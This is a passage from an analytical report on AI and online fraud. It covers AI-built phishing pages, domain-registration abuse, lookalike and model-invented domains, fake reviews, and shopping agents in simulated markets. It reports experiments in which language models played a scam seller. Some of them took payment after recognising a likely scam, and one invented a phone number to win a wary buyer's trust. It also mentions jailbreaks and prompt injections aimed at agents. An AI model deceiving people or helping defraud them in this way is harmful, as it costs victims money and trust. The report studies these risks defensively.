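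Some of these complaints matter less for phishing. One member warned that AI coding erodes a programmer's skills, but thought it could work for people who don't care about quality and "also seems viable for phishing". A login page that will be online for two days doesn't need tidy code, or search traffic if its visitors come from email. Tidy code and search traffic matter more for a fake shop that depends on Google.

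The first version of the study appeared in March 2026, and the researchers later added threads up to 10 July. From January, they saw many forum members adopt Claude for general programming. Newcomers still struggled to get anything useful from it, and many people who finished projects complained that they couldn't make money from them. Hughes and colleagues concluded that AI help had become a normal part of the work but not transformed the business.

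The study covers only open forums, so it misses closed groups, and successful criminals may keep quiet. The researchers reply that a real breakthrough would have produced a visible trade in tools and guides, as earlier breakthroughs did. This argument is persuasive for hacking tools but less so for fake shops. The researchers acknowledge that their data offer little direct insight into consumer fraud, which more professional groups seem to run. BogusBazaar's core team, for instance, had little reason to explain its methods on a public forum.

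### A model as the scammer

Many scams also need someone to talk to the victim. The job scammers in *Anansi* used templates for this as well, and one of their stock messages appeared in 113 conversations. A language model could instead write replies to suit each conversation, if its provider's safeguards allow it. Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards slow criminals down. Since late 2024, forum members have had trouble finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and the ones they find usually work for a week at most.

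In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether a scam needs a jailbreak. In a common fraud on sites like Facebook Marketplace, a seller offers a free item, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire told ten commercially available models to play a seller offering free patio furniture who wants $70 up front, or $35 now and $35 on delivery. The instructions never mentioned a scam. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded, and the same model played both seller and buyer.

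The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Meta's Muse Spark stopped to warn the buyer in 55 of its 120 conversations. The other eight models played the seller almost every time. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused outright, but in 88 conversations it let the buyer pay on delivery, which made the deal harmless. In 133 conversations, the seller recognised that the situation might be a scam and took the money anyway.

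Only the guarded buyer, who wanted evidence of a real person who could be found, usually did not pay. That buyer paid in 21% of the conversations in which the model complied, compared with 87% to 92% for the others. But the most compliant models invented the evidence. Kimi K3 gave the guarded buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

All of this cost $18.12 in tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, or 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. Those figures include both sides of the conversation, but a real scammer would pay only for the seller's side. Even at 1.5 cents each, 1,000 conversations would cost about $15, so a single $35 payment would cover them. Real buyers would probably take longer to persuade than these, who typically paid by the third turn, but conversation would still be a small part of the scammer's costs.

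The 61% figure is weak evidence of how often real people would pay, because the simulated buyers were told to want the furniture and to pay once certain conditions were met, and they knew they were in a simulation. Squire also left out the listing, the seller's account and the movement of money, where a real scammer could run into more trouble. Squire works for the security company F-Secure, but released the prompts and transcripts so others can check the results.

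The model playing the buyer sometimes mistook Muse's warnings for prompt injections. In one conversation, it ignored a warning for this reason and paid. Training web agents to distrust outside instructions may also lead them to distrust honest advice.

The experiment and the forum study can be reconciled. Safeguards can recognise a request for malware, but a request to sell furniture and collect a delivery fee looks like ordinary business. A request to a site builder for a login page looks ordinary too. However, forum members who tried to automate romance scams in 2025 said that the AI was easy to spot, and some thought that real human conversation had become more valuable. Newer models may have changed this, but Squire's experiment cannot show whether they have, because it had no human buyers.

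### Decoy pages for bots

Defenders also use fake pages. In March 2025, Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which targets crawlers that collect a site's content against its owner's wishes. It leads them into a series of linked, AI-generated pages instead of blocking them, using links that human visitors can't see. Cloudflare generates each page once, in advance, while a crawler spends time and computing power on every page it reads. A visitor that goes several links deep is almost certainly a bot, which helps Cloudflare recognise it later. To avoid spreading misinformation, the pages contain real facts, though ones unrelated to the site. AI Labyrinth isn't aimed at shopping agents, but an agent that reads a page's code could in principle follow a link that its user can't see.

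### Reading the security companies' figures

Most of the field reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Bordjiba and De la Hoz, for example, end by recommending Okta's own passwordless login. Hughes and colleagues warn that such companies have clear incentives to present small-scale experiments as a major phenomenon. This is a reason to be careful with claims about trends, but the individual sightings are still solid evidence, because a captured phishing page with a builder's tag in its code shows that someone used that builder. Remarks that go against a company's interest deserve extra weight, such as Proofpoint's statement that AI-written emails and scripts had so far had little impact.

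A bigger problem is that Proofpoint did not publish the total number of malicious addresses it detected, so readers cannot tell from its figure whether AI builders account for much of phishing or very little. If "tens of thousands" of malicious Lovable addresses means 30,000 a month, they would make up 30% of a monthly total of 100,000, but only 0.3% of a total of ten million.

Unit 42 reported that website generators made up about 40% of the AI services misused for phishing, and writing assistants about 30%. These are shares of the misused AI services, not of all phishing. Unit 42 also saw no clear signs of AI in the pages on the writing platforms, which criminals mainly used for free hosting. Malwarebytes later cited matching percentages, without naming their source, as evidence that attackers rely heavily on AI. It did not mention that much of this "AI-assisted phishing" may have involved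 no AI-generated content.

The published counts also overrepresent fakes that are easy to trace to a builder. A page on a builder's own domain is easy to attribute, but one generated with AI and moved to another server may look like any other. The true number of AI-built fakes could therefore be much higher than the published counts, even if their share of all phishing is small. Builders could reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing more data. Lovable's figure of 1,000 blocked projects a day would be much more informative if the company also published how many projects its users create and how long the malicious ones that get through stay online.

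## Domain registrations, lookalike names and addresses invented by models

Generative AI has made the pages of a fake site cheaper to produce, but an operator who wants a separate domain still has to buy one from a registrar. Each domain ending, such as .com or .shop, has a registry that runs it and sets the terms on which registrars can sell names under it. The prices and rules set by registrars and registries affect the cost of every fake site with its own domain.

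### Where phishers buy domains

ICANN, the organisation that oversees generic endings like .com, coordinated the most detailed study of what attracts phishers to particular sellers. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) started with 534,000 phishing addresses reported between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude legitimate sites that criminals had hacked, the researchers kept only domains that were less than 90 days old when reported and that a registrar or registry then disabled within a month. This left about 28,000 domains. They compared the 14,474 that had price data with about 15,400 legitimate domains from the same months. They also collected 73 features of the sellers and endings, including prices, payment methods, identity checks and speed of takedown.

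Phishers mostly chose cheap domains. Nearly half of the malicious ones had a list price of $2 or less. *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, Nosyk's later account for the Internet Society, gives a mean of $4.71, compared with $8.62 for legitimate domains. A few cost far more, including a $69 name that imitated the US Postal Service. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that price matters less to criminals with plenty of stolen cards. The study used advertised prices, which may differ from what the phishers paid.

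For a fake shop, even the higher mean is a small expense. One order for the fake ALDI television, at $86.53, would pay for 43 domains at $2 each. Price matters more to criminals who use up thousands of domains.

### The 49% figure

Nosyk and colleagues' detailed results and a later Internet Society account both report that each dollar of discount on a domain registration corresponds to 49% more malicious domains, while each dollar off the price corresponds to only 6.6% more. The paper's abstract instead applies the 49% figure to each dollar off the registration fee, so the later account is the better source to use.

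The two figures come from the same regression. It used 14 features to estimate the number of malicious domains in each of 1,066 pairs of a registrar and a domain ending, such as one registrar's .com domains. If a feature has coefficient *b*, a one-unit increase multiplies the expected number by *e*ᵇ when the other 13 features are held constant. The coefficient for a dollar of discount was 0.40, and *e*^0.40 is about 1.49, so each extra dollar of discount went with 49% more expected malicious domains. The coefficient for a dollar of price was −0.07, which gives a much smaller change.

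Confusing the two rates could badly mislead a registry. If the associations were causal, raising its price from $2 to $5 would reduce malicious registrations by about 70% at the rate of 49% per dollar, but by about 17% at 6.6% per dollar.

Discounts may matter more because registrars often discount only the first year. Honest owners eventually pay full price to renew, but phishers abandon their domains long before then. Many discounts covered only one domain per customer, but a phisher who can open accounts automatically can get around that limit.

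| Feature of the registrar or ending | Associated change in malicious domains |
|---|---|
| Registration or account creation through an API | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| One dollar more discount | +49% |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | +30% |
| One dollar lower price | +6.6% |
| Registration restrictions | −63% |
| Checks email or phone before purchase | −70% |
| Accepts bank transfers | −74% |
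| Free security certificates | −81% |

A registrar's API lets customers register domains through software, so one script can register hundreds. The 401% increase means about five times as many malicious domains.

All these figures are associations and may not reflect cause, as the last row of the table illustrates. Phishers have no obvious reason to avoid free certificates, which give their sites a padlock. More likely, the few registrars that offer them differ in other ways. Free certificates were available for only 235 of the 14,474 malicious registrations, and free hosting for only 254.

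None of the 14 features measures how many domains a registrar sells, and a big registrar will have more malicious customers simply because it has more customers. If big registrars are also more likely to offer an API, some of the 401% figure for APIs reflects their size.

A second model partly addresses this by comparing malicious domains with legitimate ones. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by only 1.3%, and restrictions lowered them by 19%. Price, payment method and speed of takedown did not reliably distinguish the two groups. Much of what attracts phishers to a registrar therefore seems to attract legitimate customers too.

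### What registration rules do

Registration restrictions are the most promising measure in the study, because they were associated with less abuse in both models. Some domain endings are open only to people in a certain region or profession, and some registries verify each buyer's identity. Even checking that a buyer's email address or phone number works was associated with 70% fewer malicious domains, although criminals can easily get disposable addresses and numbers.

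Most registrars did little to stop obvious imitation. Nosyk and colleagues tried to add two suspicious names to the registrars' shopping baskets, one combining Facebook with "login page" and the other based on Office 365. Only two registrars refused, and one of them still let an older account add the names. Another registrar automatically recommended the Facebook name for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

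A rule for one domain ending can also push criminals to another. The registry for China's .cn started requiring documents from buyers and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Spam using .cn domains fell sharply, but spammers moved to other endings. Nosyk and colleagues expect that if every registry checked identities, criminals would use stolen ones or hack legitimate sites. Either would probably still cost more than a $2 domain.

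Faster takedown had almost no association with the amount of abuse. Nosyk and colleagues also reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars, which made no clear difference. The reported domains lasted 70 minutes on average after blocklisting, compared with 61 minutes for the others. They suggest that phishers can steal enough in a short time that takedowns don't affect where they buy domains. But the sample contained only domains disabled within a month, so it could miss the slowest registrars' worst cases, where speed might matter most.

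### How many new domains are malicious

Interisle Consulting Group counted 84,961,989 domains created under generic endings in 2025 (Rose and Aaron, 2026, *Submission of Interisle research report*). By 18 May 2026, 8,496,811 of them, or 10%, had appeared on blocklists. About 98% of the blocklisted domains seemed to be malicious from the start rather than legitimate sites hacked later.

Rose and Aaron think the true share is closer to 20%, or 16.8 million domains. They reached this figure in two steps:

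1. Some criminals leave domains unused for months so that they look less suspicious. Based on the previous year's late listings, Rose and Aaron expected the blocklisted total to reach 10.1 million by the end of 2026.
2. ICANN researchers had found that for every three blocklisted domains, about two more unlisted ones came from the same registration batches. Adding two thirds to 10.1 million gives 16.8 million.

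These steps may count some domains twice, because a domain that was unlisted when the ICANN researchers checked its batch may be added to the blocklists later. But blocklists also miss many domains. The FBI published a list of more than 332,000 domains linked to FUNNULL, a company under US sanctions that supplies infrastructure to online fraudsters. Only 56.6% of them ever appeared on the blocklists that Interisle monitored.

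Other estimates are higher. WhoisXML API, a company that sells domain data, estimates that about a quarter of new registrations are malicious, according to Domain Name Wire's *What percentage of new domain registrations are for malicious purposes?* (2026). Infoblox, a security company, also estimates about a quarter, but includes domains that are only suspicious. The 10% is the firmest of these numbers because it requires no projection, but it covers domains used to send spam and control malware as well as those with fake websites. Bitaab and colleagues' classifier flagged 4% of new shopping domains.

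The abuse is very uneven. Five registrars sold half of all the blocklisted domains, and one had 88% of its new domains blocklisted. At GoDaddy, the largest seller, less than 5% were. Abuse can also stay low during fast growth. The .xyz domain almost doubled in size during 2025, yet less than 4% of its new domains were blocklisted. Rose and Aaron could not tell how its registry had managed this.

The .loan ending grew from about 7,000 domains in January 2024 to 132,258 by September 2025. Rose and Aaron found 76,892 on blocklists and linked another 31,777 to them through shared registrars, hosting, timing and naming patterns. Together these made up more than 82% of .loan domains. About 100,000 .loan names consisted only of digits. Registrars or the registry removed just 7% of the blocklisted domains before their first anniversary and none of the linked ones.

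Aaron describes an even larger case, in which a malware operation registered at least 350,000 .bond domains through one registrar in 2025. The operation continued after security researchers exposed it.

### The industry's objections

In CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, Christian Dawson, who heads the i2Coalition, a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, criticised Interisle's count, first for its definition of abuse. ICANN's contracts define abuse as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of these. Interisle also counted scam and fraud sites. Its count could include a shop that takes payment and sends nothing, even if the shop isn't abuse under the contracts. Interisle's definition is more useful for a web agent that shops.

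Dawson also argued that a blocklist entry is too little evidence for suspending a domain. An email filter can block a domain on moderate suspicion and quickly correct a mistake. Suspension takes down every website and mailbox on the domain, which could affect thousands of innocent users if it belongs to a hosting service. This is a good argument against automatic suspension, but it does not show that the count is wrong. Aaron pointed out in his reply, *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, that Interisle had never proposed automatic suspension.

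Their disagreement over sources affects the count more directly. Dawson noted that two blocklists supplied most of Interisle's data, and that every extra list adds false alarms. Aaron answered that the lists overlap so little that using fewer would miss much of the abuse. Both can be right, and checking a sample of the listed domains by hand, as Bitaab and colleagues did with their flagged shops, would do more to settle the matter.

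Dawson is more accurate on prices than Rose and Aaron. He says INFERMAL linked abuse to discounts more than to base prices, whereas they repeat the 49% figure as an effect of price. Aaron's best argument is about incentives. A registrar is paid when it sells a malicious domain and doesn't have to refund the buyer if it later suspends the name.

### Kinds of lookalike names

Typosquatting now covers several tricks, some of which do not depend on typing errors. The examples below imitate an invented shop, Blue Pear, at bluepear.example. The endings .example and .test are reserved, so nobody can register these names.

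| Kind | Invented example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | bluepaer.example | A slip of the fingers or a quick glance |
| Similar character | b1uepear.example | A "1" that looks like an "l" |
| Different ending | bluepear.test | Not remembering the right ending |
| Added word | bluepear-returns.example | Not knowing which domains the shop owns |
| Same sound | bluepair.example | Hearing the name rather than reading it |
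| Brand in front | bluepear.parcels.test | Reading only the start of the address |

In the last example, the registered domain is parcels.test. Its owner can put any words in front of it for free, including a brand's name. *MalURLBench* (2026) tests disguises both there and in the text after the domain, and finds that 12 popular language models often accept them.

### How many lookalikes do harm

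*Squatspotting*, which Wung, Kranig and colleagues presented in May 2025, has the broadest recent count of lookalike domains. The researchers searched for registered names that resembled 721 of the web's most popular domains. In September 2024 they found 2,305,556 that led to an internet address, or about 3,200 for each popular domain. They then visited every name with an automated browser, compared screenshots and checked the names against Google's Safe Browsing blocklist.

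Only 5,739 names, about 0.25%, were malicious. At least 24% were parked, meaning they showed adverts or an offer to sell the domain, or belonged to a parking service. Another 10% were legitimate sites with no connection to the popular domain. Such coincidences are common because the search allowed two changed letters, which can easily produce a different word. Nearly half of the names returned no web page.

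The true number of harmful lookalikes is probably higher. Safe Browsing lists only what Google has found, cloaking can hide a fake page from an automated browser, and some of the inactive names may be held for later use. Even so, most lookalikes on any given day probably do nothing worse than show adverts, so large counts of registrations call for caution. For example, SecurityBrief reported that Decodo, a web data company, had found 28,212 registered lookalikes of 20 heavily visited sites, but the figure does not show how many harmed anyone.

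In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) collected 1.52 million domains that at least five security scanners had flagged and that first appeared on VirusTotal, a scanning service, between January and May 2026. They judged that attackers had created 1,357,921 of these, of which only 8.4% contained the name of a well-known brand.

That percentage is rough because Mashood and Nabeel searched for exact brand names within the registered domain, so they missed misspellings and brand names in subdomains. They also counted some domains that don't imitate any brand. For example, Logitech ranked second because 5,900 domains contained "logi", but "login" contains it too. Even so, lookalikes would make up half of the attackers' domains only if correcting these errors raised the figure sixfold.

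Half of the attackers' domains were less than 60 days old when they first appeared on VirusTotal, and 30% were no more than a week old. A new domain is therefore a useful warning sign, though many honest shops have new domains too. Mashood and Nabeel also report that 78% of the domains were registered in bulk, but this figure is less convincing because they treated any five malicious domains bought from one registrar on one day as a batch. Rose and Aaron's figures show that Namecheap alone sold more than 2,000 malicious domains on an average day in 2025, so unrelated buyers could easily end up in the same batch.

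### An agent that never mistypes

A web agent doesn't make typing errors, so simple misspellings should catch it less often than they catch people, but this removes only a small part of the danger. The malicious names in Wung and colleagues' study were mostly a brand with an added word, which no typing error would produce. In Mashood and Nabeel's data, most malicious names did not resemble a brand, and the fake ALDI shop did not need a lookalike name either. Visitors reach such sites through adverts, search results and messages, and an agent can follow the same links.

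To judge bluepear-returns.example, an agent has to know whether Blue Pear owns it. It can't tell from the spelling, because companies register many odd-looking domains themselves, for new products or to keep the names away from criminals. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) tested four models from Google and Anthropic on 36 brands that phishers often imitate. For each brand, they took up to 50 domains that it owned and up to 50 that it didn't, and asked each model whether the brand owned each one.

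When asked from memory whether a domain belonged to a brand, the models almost always answered no, so they rarely accepted a fake but wrongly rejected 74% to 92% of the brands' own domains. An agent that relied on these answers would reject most of a company's legitimate sites. When the models could look up the registration record, which can name the owner, they wrongly rejected only 20% to 33% of the brands' domains. Web search did not reliably help, partly because the search tool often failed.

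Looking up registration records probably works less well in practice. Mashood and Nabeel used these records to decide which domains the brands owned, so the models were often checking the same source that determined the correct answers. They also chose famous brands, while an agent may shop at small companies that hide their registration details. Free privacy services were available for 97% of the malicious registrations in INFERMAL, and honest owners use such services too.

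The wording of a domain name may also influence the models. *ClaimMirage* (2026), as its full title indicates, is about how self-claims in domain names change language models' threat judgments. An attacker can add a reassuring word to a name at no extra cost.

### Addresses that models invent

Phantom domains are addresses that models invent, comparable to the ones people mistype. In Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, researchers asked a model where to log in to 50 brands and received 131 addresses. The brands did not control 34% of them. Of the 131, nearly 30% were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5% belonged to unrelated businesses.

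An attacker can buy a domain that a model has invented and wait for a model to send someone there. The attacker needs no advert or email, and the domain will not be on a blocklist when it first goes online. An agent is especially exposed if it opens an address from memory without looking it up.

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, is the largest study of the problem. Unit 42 generated 685,339 prompts about the services of 913 brands, gave them to two models at three levels of randomness, and collected 2.1 million different addresses from the answers. Threat databases listed 13,229 of these, or 0.61%, as malicious. Most of the malicious addresses involved malware. Only 16% of them, or about one in every thousand addresses collected, involved phishing.

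A further 809,455 addresses did not work, but an attacker could not have bought most of them. About half were made-up pages on real domains, and another 39.5% were made-up subdomains, like returns.bluepear.example. Normally only a domain's owner can create either. In the remaining 10.8%, or about 87,630 addresses, the domain itself was unregistered.

Unit 42 reports about 250,000 phantom domains available for registration, but it does not explain how they could come from 87,630 addresses that contain only one domain each. Unless the categories mean something different from what Unit 42 describes, there can be at most 87,630 such domains.

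Even the lower number probably overstates the risk in ordinary use, because Unit 42 designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. For example, if a user asks for the address of a portal that doesn't exist, the model may supply one. Both models were also small, inexpensive versions from April and June 2025, so the rates may not apply to the larger and newer models now behind many agents. The rates also differed between the two models, with 44.6% of one's addresses leading nowhere, compared with 27.5% of the other's.

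### Montana Empire

Unit 42 also monitored whether anyone registered the invented domains. On 8 March 2026, its system produced 13 addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled the online marketplace of a national postal service. Both models invented the domain, even at the lowest randomness setting. Someone registered it 23 days later, on 31 March, and put up a copy of the marketplace.

The site ran on a phishing kit called Montana Empire, which collected card details, bank transfers and identity document data. Its operator could also relay one-time codes by hand. Files on the server showed that the attacker had built the kit with an AI coding assistant. The assistant helped copy the real shop, write the server code and send stolen data over Telegram.

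The case shows that a model can predict a domain that a criminal will later buy, but not that the criminal got the name from a model. Unit 42 argues that both arrived at it "via the same mechanism", but the tasks it lists from the assistant's logs do not include choosing a domain. Criminals were also choosing names that combine a brand with an obvious word long before language models existed. Unit 42 does not report that a model sent anyone to the site.

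Another of its cases supports the simpler explanation. An attacker registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates on 1 April 2025, about 11 months before Unit 42's system produced the same name, so the attacker did not need Unit 42's prompts to think of it. The date also conflicts with Unit 42's statement that both models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains, because one of the models was not released until June 2025.

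Unit 42 describes four other cases, with leads of 35 to 51 days. It does not say how many domains on its watchlist were registered, or how many of those were harmless. Without these numbers, readers cannot tell how well an invented name predicts an attack.

The predictions could still help defenders, because a brand can prompt models for its own phantom domains and register the most common ones first. If there are 87,630 phantom domains across 913 brands, each brand has about 96 on average. Registering all 96 at INFERMAL's mean price for legitimate domains would cost about $830 for the first year. A bank can afford that, but renewals usually cost more, and new models may invent new names. An attacker needs to register only one name that the brand missed, which would probably cost a few dollars.

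## Experiments on synthetic reviews

The operator of a shop on a newly registered domain can fill its pages with fake customer reviews. Researchers have tested whether readers can tell reviews written by language models from real ones.

### People and chatbots score no better than chance

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) used 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews drawn at random from a sample of 1,000. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other half from product details, with instructions to imitate the length, tone, slang and spelling mistakes of real reviews. The researchers compared the two halves as groups, without pairing each real review with a generated one.

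The judges were 288 British adults, chosen to resemble the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each judged all 50 reviews, knowing that some were AI-generated. They were right 50.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven language models then judged the same reviews, three times each.

| Judge | Real reviews accepted as real | Generated reviews accepted as real |
|---|---|---|
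| People | 65.8% | 64.2% |
| o1 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 69.3% |

People accepted real and generated reviews at almost the same rate, so they were close to guessing, although their average confidence was 67%. Five of the models accepted generated reviews more often than real ones. Even o1, which had written the fakes, recognised only one in 75 attempts. The models' reported accuracy ranged from 36% to 50%, but the 36%, for Gemma, looks like an error because the rates in the table give 43%.

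People and models made different mistakes. The higher a review's star rating, the more likely people were to call it fake, whether or not it was, so negative fakes fooled them most easily. The models tended to classify longer reviews as real.

Both habits probably lowered the scores on this set. The generated reviews averaged 3.9 stars and 66 words, and the real ones 4.4 stars and 36 words, so the fakes had the features that people and models trusted. Meng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups, but a test on 25 reviews per group can easily miss a difference that exists. Reviews matched for rating and length might have produced somewhat better scores.

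### Specialised detectors do better on long text

Results from 2026 mostly confirm the finding about people. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts, some written by models from six families, and concluded that people cannot tell which ones models wrote. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, cites an exception, in which people who write with language models every day identified generated non-fiction with high accuracy. Familiarity with the models made no difference in Meng and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a short review offers fewer clues or because few participants used models that often.

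Meng and colleagues tested only general-purpose chatbots, so their finding about machines needs more qualification. Specialised detectors did far better on academic peer reviews in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones. GPTZero caught 95.8% and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones. The detectors' developers may have trained them on the same human reviews, which would make the measured error rates lower than the true ones.

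These detectors might do worse on shopping sites. A peer review usually runs to several paragraphs, while the real Amazon reviews in Meng and colleagues' larger sample averaged 30 words. However, Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Salminen and colleagues in which people struggled to spot generated product reviews but a model trained for the task did well. They also cite work suggesting that detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

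Detectors have more trouble with honest customers who use AI to improve their writing. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a detector called MELD flagged about 0.1% of human peer reviews and almost all generated ones. It also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had polished while keeping every point. Suppose a shopping site has 1,000 reviews, including 100 generated fakes and 200 honest reviews polished with AI. At MELD's rates, the site would catch nearly all the generated fakes but also flag 79 of the honest polished reviews. It would still miss nearly all false reviews that people were paid to write by hand.

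### The price of a fake review

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) measured what sellers paid for reviews before generative tools were widely available. From October 2019 to June 2020, the study followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid a cash commission, averaging $6.24.

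The refund cost the seller less than it seems, because Amazon passed most of the purchase price back to the seller. For a product with price *P* that costs *M* to make, the full cost of one review was

*M* + *P*(*t* + *f* + *c*) + *B*

where *t* is the sales tax rate, *f* is PayPal's fee, *c* is Amazon's share of each sale and *B* is any cash commission to the reviewer. He and colleagues put *t* at 6.56%, *f* at 2.9% and *c* at 8% for many products. A review of a $25 product that cost $15 to make therefore cost the seller $15 + $25 × 0.1746, or $19.37, without a cash commission. A hundred of them cost about $1,940.

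The seller made $8 on each genuine sale, so a fake review paid for itself if it brought in 2.4 more sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller needed 8.1 more sales to break even. Fake reviews were therefore most profitable for goods that were cheap to make relative to their price.

Generated text costs far less. A hundred 66-word reviews come to roughly 9,000 tokens. If product details, instructions and any reasoning by the model bring the total to 1,000 tokens per review, the hundred reviews would use 100,000 tokens and cost $1 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Squire's simulated scam conversations cost 1.5 cents each. At that price, 100 reviews would cost $1.50, which suggests that the estimate is about right.

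The $19 price of a fake review covered goods, tax and fees, and it bought a review that was already on Amazon. If a review takes five minutes to write and a writer earns $12 an hour, the text is worth $1. A language model could therefore save at most about a twentieth of the $19, so it would be misleading to conclude that AI has cut the price of a fake review to a cent.

### Posting reviews costs more than writing them

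A fraudster who runs a shop's website can publish 1,000 reviews on it for $10, using invented names and dates, without anyone having to buy anything. For the price of another domain, the fraudster can also set up a review site that appears independent and recommends the shop.

Posting fake reviews on Amazon is much harder. The sellers in He and colleagues' study recruited only people in the United States who had an Amazon account and a history of good reviews. Because the recruits bought the product, Amazon labelled their reviews as verified purchases. Sellers had recruits search for the product by keyword because direct links might have alerted Amazon. A language model can write the review, but the seller still needs an established account and a purchase. The account and purchase probably now make up almost the whole cost, although the 2020 prices may have changed since.

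Amazon eventually deleted about a third of the reviews on these products, but this was a weak deterrent. Deletion took more than 100 days on average, while half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less. The rise in average ratings disappeared within about a month, so sellers had gained most of the benefit before Amazon acted. Deletion would matter even less to a fraudster who planned to abandon the listing within weeks.

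Posting a fake review attacking a competitor's product costs more than posting one praising your own, because you pay the competitor's full price and get none of it back. For a $25 product, the total is about $27 with tax and the PayPal fee. Negative fakes, which people find hardest to recognise, are therefore also the most expensive to post as verified purchases. Sites that accept reviews from anyone don't have this protection.

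A web agent can judge a review better by where it appears and whether the reviewer bought the product than by how it is written. But a verified purchase proves only that someone paid for the product, and the seller may have refunded them.

### Legal penalties

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR News' *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The rule also bans companies from paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative, and from running review sites that they claim are independent.

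Enforcement started slowly. By December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case (DLA Piper, 2025) and had sent warning letters to ten companies. In April 2026, it accused the supplement seller TruHeight of publishing several thousand five-star reviews that its employees had written. The FTC's final order requires TruHeight and its two owners to pay $750,000. If there were 3,000 fake reviews, that is $250 per review, far more than each cost to write, though the case also covered unproven health claims.

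A case from May 2026 is closer to a fabricated environment. The government sued Premium Home Service for allegedly advertising local repair businesses that did not exist and posting five-star reviews for them (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026). Shein's $100 million settlement in November is much larger, but it also covered shipping times and the origin of cotton. Its terms on reviews concern suppressing negative ones (D'Innocenzio, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, 2026).

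In all these cases, the government could identify a company to hold responsible. The rule probably does little to deter an anonymous operator abroad who uses a shop for a few weeks.

The FTC has also retreated from pursuing toolmakers. In 2024, it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving subscribers the means to produce false reviews, and ordered the company not to sell any service dedicated to generating reviews. The agency later set the order aside, partly because it considered it an undue burden on AI innovation, according to LexBlog. The law therefore raises the cost of publishing fake reviews more than the cost of generating them.

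### Whether agents believe sellers' claims

Fake reviews aimed at agents are worth buying only if they change what the agents choose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) examined a closely related question in a simulated market developed at Microsoft and Arizona State University. Language models acted on behalf of both the customers and the businesses, which were Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

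Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. An order that met every requirement was worth a fixed value minus the price. If anything was missing, the order was worth nothing and the customer lost the money paid, so a good agent had to check the details before paying.

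The researchers then changed how some businesses described themselves. One version listed false credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin restaurant guide. Another used social proof (evidence that other people approve), with a claim of more than 50,000 satisfied customers and an invented quotation from one of them. Other versions warned customers about competitors or contained prompt injections. The researchers counted how many payments the manipulative businesses received.

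| Customer's model | False credentials and social proof | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments | Often took all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, with these two especially vulnerable | Often took all payments |
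| Qwen3-14B | Too few payments to judge | Too few payments to judge |

A fraudster who wrote the same boast for every visitor would have gained nothing from Sonnet 4.5 but could have won extra orders from the weaker models. All of these models are now at least a year old, so the ranking is weak evidence about the agents people use today.

The experiment also tested a weak form of social proof. The claims were in the business's own description, where customers might expect exaggeration, and the market had no separate reviews or star ratings. An agent that ignores "50,000+ satisfied customers" in an advert might still trust 500 separate reviews with names, dates and a few complaints, even if the operator of a fake shop wrote them all.

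When several businesses made offers, the agents chose the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Even Sonnet 4.5, which best resisted manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although for GPT-4.1 the advantage was only 4.5-fold among contractors. Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better, but a fraudulent business could win the order without any reviews by replying before its honest competitors.

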